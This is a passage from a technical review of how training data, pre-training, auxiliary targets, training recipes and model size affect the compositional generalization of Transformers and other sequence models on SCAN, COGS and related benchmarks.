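If the same Transformer design can learn different rules depending on its seed or weight penalty, its failure on add-jump may be weak evidence about the architecture. Several groups have changed only the data or training procedure for a standard Transformer, and some of these changes bring its add-jump score close to 100%.

### More verbs in the training set

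In the add-jump training set, the only verbs combined with modifiers are "walk", "run", "look" and the irregular "turn". Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, tested whether more verbs would help. They added words such as "swim" and "clap", each with its own action and the same grammar as "walk". They dropped some of the old commands to keep the training set no larger than the original 13,204, so with 100 verbs, each verb had about 132 commands. "Jump" still appeared only by itself, and the test set stayed the same.

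Accuracy rose with the number of verbs until both the Transformer and an LSTM were nearly perfect. The Transformer matched CGPS, the model with separate primitive and function embeddings. In a harder version with ten isolated verbs instead of one, the best Transformer got 94.5% of 77,060 test commands right.

Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, extended the experiment to around-right and let the training set grow. Their scores are means of five runs of a three-layer Transformer:

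| Training set | Add-jump | Around-right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 ± 1.7 | 19.9 ± 10.4 |
| 2 times augmented | 77.4 ± 17.7 | 73.0 ± 20.1 |
| 20 times augmented | 99.7 ± 0.3 | 99.4 ± 0.7 |
| 200 times augmented | 99.9 ± 0.0 | 99.0 ± 1.0 |

Variety in the training data seems to matter more than quantity. When Zhou and colleagues kept the larger vocabulary of the 20-fold set but cut the data to the size of the 2-fold set, around-right accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 73.0% for the 2-fold set itself. They also copied the whole vocabulary 200 times and rewrote the data set with each copy. This raised around-right accuracy from 19.9% to 95.5% without adding any new kind of command or requiring knowledge of which words are verbs.

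They attribute these gains to memorising becoming harder. Each new word adds input–output pairs that a memorising model has to store, while a model that has learned the rules can reuse them. Larger data sets also repeat each example less often in the same number of training steps. Memorising in this sense is broader than the single-JUMP rule, which Kharitonov and Chaabouni's Transformers did not follow on SCAN.

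The extra examples have to show the verbs in enough combined commands. Patel and colleagues trained a Transformer on a skewed set in which 10% of the verbs had 500 combined commands each, 30% had ten, and the rest had one. It did poorly, so a verb that appears in a single combination adds little. When each verb had enough commands, 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number, were enough for a high score.

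The number of verbs may also explain why Transformers do better on COGS, a benchmark that turns English sentences into logical formulas. COGS tests three isolated words, and its training set supports them with 80 other verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 proper nouns. As Patel and colleagues removed more of these supporting words while keeping the training set at 2,500 examples, accuracy fell steadily.

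Gains on real questions are smaller. On GeoQuery, a set of questions about geography, the best augmentation raised the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' Transformer from 42.4% to 47.9% on the split that withholds query structures from training, where new words are only part of the difficulty.

### What happens to the word "jump"

When the training data contains more verbs, the embedding of "jump" moves closer to those of the other verbs. Patel and colleagues found this by three measures of distance, in both the Transformer and the LSTM. Zhou and colleagues projected the embeddings onto the direction along which the embeddings of the whole vocabulary vary most. After training on the original data, "jump" was at −0.84 and the other three verbs were between 0.02 and 0.75. After training on the 20-fold set, all four were between 0.41 and 0.75.

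The embedding shift is only correlated with the higher scores, but a second experiment by Patel and colleagues makes it a more plausible cause. They trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then continued training on the original SCAN data. The model did very badly on add-jump when all its weights could change, but it was nearly perfect when they froze the encoder and decoder and trained only the embeddings and output layer.

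The Transformer can therefore store the rules that add-jump requires and apply them to a new verb. But training on the three verbs in the original data moved a network that already had these rules to a different solution. These results fit both sides of the argument, since the architecture permits composition but its inductive bias doesn't favour it when the training data provide little evidence for it.

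A third experiment tests the effect of the output symbol separately, which none of the comparisons on PCFG SET did. Patel and colleagues still showed "jump" only on its own in training but changed its meaning, so that "jump" gave WALK and "jump twice" gave WALK WALK. A Transformer solved this version almost perfectly. An unfamiliar input word is evidently not a major obstacle if the decoder has already produced its action in combination, and add-jump is hard mostly because the model must use JUMP next to other actions for the first time.

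### Pre-training on English text

T5 is a Transformer that Google pre-trained to fill in missing stretches of text. Furrer and colleagues continued training five sizes of it, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, on SCAN. The table compares them with the smallest size trained from scratch and with Dessì and Baroni's ConvS2S. The last column is the average over SCAN's three maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits.

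| Model | Add-jump | Around-right | Length | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, from scratch | 1.4% | 5.3% | 19.4% | 0.9% |
| T5-small | 84.1% | 31.8% | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| T5-base | 99.5% | 33.2% | 14.4% | 15.4% |
| T5-large | 98.3% | 46.8% | 5.2% | 10.1% |
| T5-3B | 99.0% | 27.4% | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| T5-11B | 98.3% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| ConvS2S | 69.2% | 56.7% | about 0% | not reported |

The first two rows have the same architecture, so the 83-point difference on add-jump comes from pre-training alone. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pre-training places similar words close together, which helps most when a test swaps one word for another. The added verbs suggest the same explanation.

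The results in the other columns limit the claim. Pre-training lowers accuracy on the length split, where the largest model does worst. No pre-trained model reaches the ConvS2S score on around-right, though the scores there for T5-large and larger models each come from a single run. Beyond T5-base, accuracy on SCAN does not improve steadily with model size.

Pre-training may also change what add-jump measures. A pre-trained model has already seen "jump" beside "twice", "and", "left" and thousands of other words in English text, so the word is familiar even though the action sequences are new. Passing add-jump then shows that the model can apply its knowledge of English to SCAN, which is a different ability from learning a verb from one command.

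### Extra training targets

Another way to change the training is to ask the model for more than the answer. Jiang and Bansal (2021), in *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks*, had a Transformer predict two counters along with each action. One gives the number of repetitions still to come, and the other gives the number of actions left in the current repetition. For "walk left thrice" the three target sequences are:

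| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | LTURN | WALK | LTURN | WALK | LTURN | WALK |
| Repetitions to come | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions left in this one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At test time the model receives no counters and has to predict them itself. Accuracy on the length split rose from 0% to 100%. It also rose from 7.7% to an average of 99.9% on the first MCD split, from 3.3% to an average of 90.1% on the second, and from 6.1% to an average of 98.2% on the third. Both counters were necessary, as the model scored 16% on the first MCD split with only the first counter and 43% with only the second.

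The counters raised add-jump accuracy only from 95.8% to 98.3% because Jiang and Bansal's baseline Transformer already had the separate word embeddings, noise and penalties of CGPS. The high baseline score is evidence for the CGPS design, so the effect of the counters is better judged on the splits where that design fails.

More data did not always help. The model scored 97.8% on the first MCD split when trained on 418 commands, all with counters, but 72.7% when trained on all 8,365 commands with counters on only 418 of them. Jiang and Bansal think the commands without counters made the model more likely to fit whole commands as single units.

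The counters come from SCAN's grammar, so they give the model part of the structure it is supposed to learn on its own. For natural language, someone would have to approximate the grammar or write the counters by hand. The experiment does show that a Transformer can represent the structure when training encourages it to.

### Training time and embedding scale

Even with the same data and architecture, results can depend heavily on the training recipe. The standard Transformer published with COGS scored 35%. Csordás and colleagues raised this to 81%, mostly by training for longer. The original recipe used early stopping, which ends training when accuracy or loss on a validation set stops improving. Turning off early stopping alone in the original code raised the score to 65%.

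The other 16 points came from several changes together: a fixed learning rate, no label smoothing (a technique that discourages overconfident predictions), and a different scale for the embeddings. The scale matters because absolute position vectors that are much larger than the word vectors drown out the words. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied the word vectors by √d, where d is their length. Csordás and colleagues instead divided the position vectors by √d and started the word vectors at a size that doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary. They compared both schemes with no scaling at all:

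| Embedding scale | COGS validation | COGS test | PCFG SET validation | PCFG SET productivity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors × √d | 100% | 78% | 92% | 47% |
| No scaling | 100% | 62% | 97% | 63% |
| Position vectors ÷ √d | 100% | 80% | 96% | 65% |

The new scheme beats the original by only two points on COGS, so the learning rate and label smoothing probably account for most of the remaining gain. The scale matters more on PCFG SET, where the original scheme was unstable, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

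Csordás and colleagues raised the PCFG SET systematicity score from the 72% reported by Hupkes and colleagues to 96%. They attribute the first 15 points to training for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25. Sharing weights between layers and using relative positions added the other nine. But longer training may not be enough by itself. On the productivity test, their long runs with the original embedding scale averaged 47%, slightly below the 50% that Hupkes and colleagues got from short runs.

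The same sensitivity appears on SCAN's around-right split, where Zhou's baseline widens the range of published scores for a standard Transformer to 19.9–97.6%. Differences in recipe could therefore easily explain why ConvS2S seems to win some comparisons on this split and lose others. On add-jump, however, no published change of recipe alone has raised a standard Transformer's score far above zero, though Csordás and colleagues did not test their recipe on that split.

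### Why ordinary validation data hide the difference

Dessì and Baroni avoided ordinary validation data on SCAN because almost any well-trained model would answer it correctly, and COGS has the same problem. Models with the three embedding scales in the table all score 100% on COGS validation data, but their test scores range from 62% to 80%, so validation accuracy can't be used to choose the best scale.

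Early stopping can also understate how well a model handles new combinations. The COGS recipe checked the validation set every 500 steps and stopped after five checks without progress. Training therefore ended within 2,500 steps of validation performance levelling off, even if accuracy on new combinations was still rising. Csordás and colleagues found that in some runs the model chosen this way had less than half of its eventual test accuracy.

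A validation set of new combinations would solve this only if researchers scored it by accuracy. The usual alternative is the loss, the average of −ln p over the correct outputs, where p is the probability that the model gives each one. On COGS and CFQ, Csordás and colleagues found that loss and accuracy on the new combinations rose together. An invented case with two test items shows how that can happen:

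| Stage | p for item 1 | p for item 2 | Items correct | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.4 (wrong) | 0.2 (wrong) | 0 of 2 | 1.26 |
| Late | 0.9 (right) | 0.01 (wrong) | 1 of 2 | 2.36 |

The model has improved, but it now assigns very high probability to its one remaining wrong answer, which raises the loss by more than the improvement lowers it. Stopping at the lowest loss would select the earlier, worse model.

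Tuning on the test set, as in Dessì and Baroni's hyperparameter search for ConvS2S, avoids the problem but creates another. Csordás and colleagues recommend that each benchmark supply two sets of new combinations, one for development and a harder one for the final test.

### Model size and coverage

Ontañón and colleagues found that making a Transformer larger without changing its data did not help on add-jump, where all six sizes scored 1.0% or lower. The same models improved on PCFG SET's systematicity test, from 52.7% for the smallest to about 75% for the larger ones, so extra capacity helps with some novel compositions. Patel and colleagues found that larger Transformers did worse on add-jump at a given number of verbs, although more verbs reduced the harm. Kharitonov and Chaabouni saw the opposite when they widened their very small Transformer, so the best size probably lies between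 the extremes.

Increasing size has helped more in other settings. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built families of tasks by combining K modules from a set of M, which gives roughly Mᴷ combinations. Plain feedforward networks learned to handle unseen combinations as the networks and the number of training tasks grew, and Transformers scaled even better in a supplementary experiment. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of such families, a network can approximate every task to within an error ε with a number of neurons that grows as 1/√ε + M. With K = 3, doubling M from 16 to 32 multiplies the combinations by eight, from 4,096 to 32,768, while the M term only doubles, so memorising the combinations takes increasingly more network capacity than learning the modules.

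The scaling result holds only if every module appears in training and no group of modules appears only in isolation from the others. "Jump" breaks the second condition by design, so the result does not guarantee success on add-jump. Adding other verbs leaves "jump" just as isolated, but Transformers still pass, presumably because they can learn its role from a hundred other verbs. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, reached a similar conclusion about image models, where seeing more combinations of concepts helped but seeing more images alone did not.

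Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, offer a reason that published results on Transformers conflict. They trained small models to apply chains of functions to strings of letters, such as sorting a string or returning its most frequent letter. Some chains are equivalent, as when sorting a string and then finding its most frequent letter gives the same result as the reverse order. Models trained only on final answers got 70% right when every test chain had an equivalent in training, compared with 4% when none did.

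Patel's WALK experiment fits this pattern. If "jump" means WALK, then "jump twice" has the same output as "walk twice", which is in the training set. In the original split, no training command has the output JUMP JUMP.

Pruthi and colleagues also varied coverage by making functions common at some positions in training and at different positions in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, even for models trained to write out each intermediate result, which otherwise combined functions well. Models with three layers and models with 12 showed similar trends.

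Model size also made little difference on a dataset closer to SCAN. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) trained decoder-only Transformers on SCAN-like commands and tested them on commands with 5 to 12 verbs. Accuracy was between about 40% and 60%, depending on length, and hardly changed between one layer and ten. Models trained only on single-verb commands did worse, at 35% to 47%, but using more than two verbs per training command added little further improvement.

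An and Du also measured how predictably a model builds the vector for a phrase from the vectors for its parts. They call the discrepancy homomorphism error. For a modifier m and a verb e it is

error = average of ‖F(Φ(e), Φ(m)) − Φ(m(e))‖²

where Φ gives the model's internal vector and F is a small network trained to predict the phrase from its parts. When they inserted meaningless words into the training commands, the error rose and accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, with the error accounting for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the error to the training loss improved accuracy (p = 0.023).

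However, this interpretation is doubtful because the training penalty defines the phrase vector as the average of the verb and modifier vectors that F receives. A network F that learned to average would have no error in any model, compositional or not. The penalty may help for some other reason.

Larger language models are harder to judge. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) reports that in 2022 experiments by Qiu and colleagues on turning sentences into formal queries, fine-tuning larger models either didn't help or made results worse. Giving examples in the prompt worked better as models grew, but smaller fine-tuned models still scored higher. Current models are far more capable than any of these. SCAN is a poor test of them because their training data contains "jump" in many combinations and may well include text about SCAN itself. Pruthi and colleagues note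 that when a model's training data is unknown, a high score can come from either composition or recall. The most complete set of SCAN scores for pre-trained models still seems to be the one for T5 from 2020.

In one test, Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, was fine-tuned to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially on new implementations of functions that appeared in the fine-tuning data, but very little on functions that did not.

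### The same data for ConvS2S

The main argument for architecture is that ConvS2S reached 69.2% on the original add-jump data, with three regular verbs, no pre-training and no extra targets. Selection on test data inflates this figure but doesn't explain the gap. Zhou's Transformer overtook ConvS2S only after the 2-fold augmentation, and the Transformer's accuracy still varied widely between runs.

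Nobody seems to have trained ConvS2S on the data sets with added verbs. Patel and colleagues tested Transformers and LSTMs, and Zhou and colleagues tested only Transformers. There is also no published ConvS2S score on SCAN after pre-training on English or with Jiang and Bansal's counters. ConvS2S has already had plenty of tuning, so a fair comparison mainly requires training it on the same data.

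A convolutional model would probably improve too, since the LSTM did, and with 100 verbs both it and the Transformer might score close to 100%. Comparing them at intermediate numbers of verbs would be more useful, because it would show how many verbs each architecture needs. Convolutional models may need fewer, as hinted by Kharitonov and Chaabouni's "thrice" task, on which ConvS2S needed far fewer examples than a narrow Transformer.

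Two studies come close to the missing experiment. *From SCAN to Real Data* (2020) augmented SCAN and found that recurrent, convolutional and Transformer models could all use new words in combination. But as Patel and colleagues point out, the new words in that study all meant JUMP, and the training data already contained JUMP in combination. Their WALK experiment shows that a Transformer handles this version easily, so results on it can't show how the architectures differ on add-jump.

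Wold and colleagues gave ConvS2S, a Transformer and a recurrent network identical training data from a version of SCAN with eight verbs. Each command joins two phrases, and for a given conjunction one chosen verb never appears in the first phrase during training but always does in the test. They varied how evenly the eight verbs were distributed in the second phrase, measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

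H is 0 if the second phrase always contains the chosen verb, and 3 bits if all eight verbs are equally common. All three architectures generalised better as H rose, and the number of distinct training commands did not explain the gain. The data therefore matter for ConvS2S as well as for the Transformer. But the chosen verb appears with modifiers in the other phrase during training, so the experiment does not test the problem on which the models differ in add-jump.
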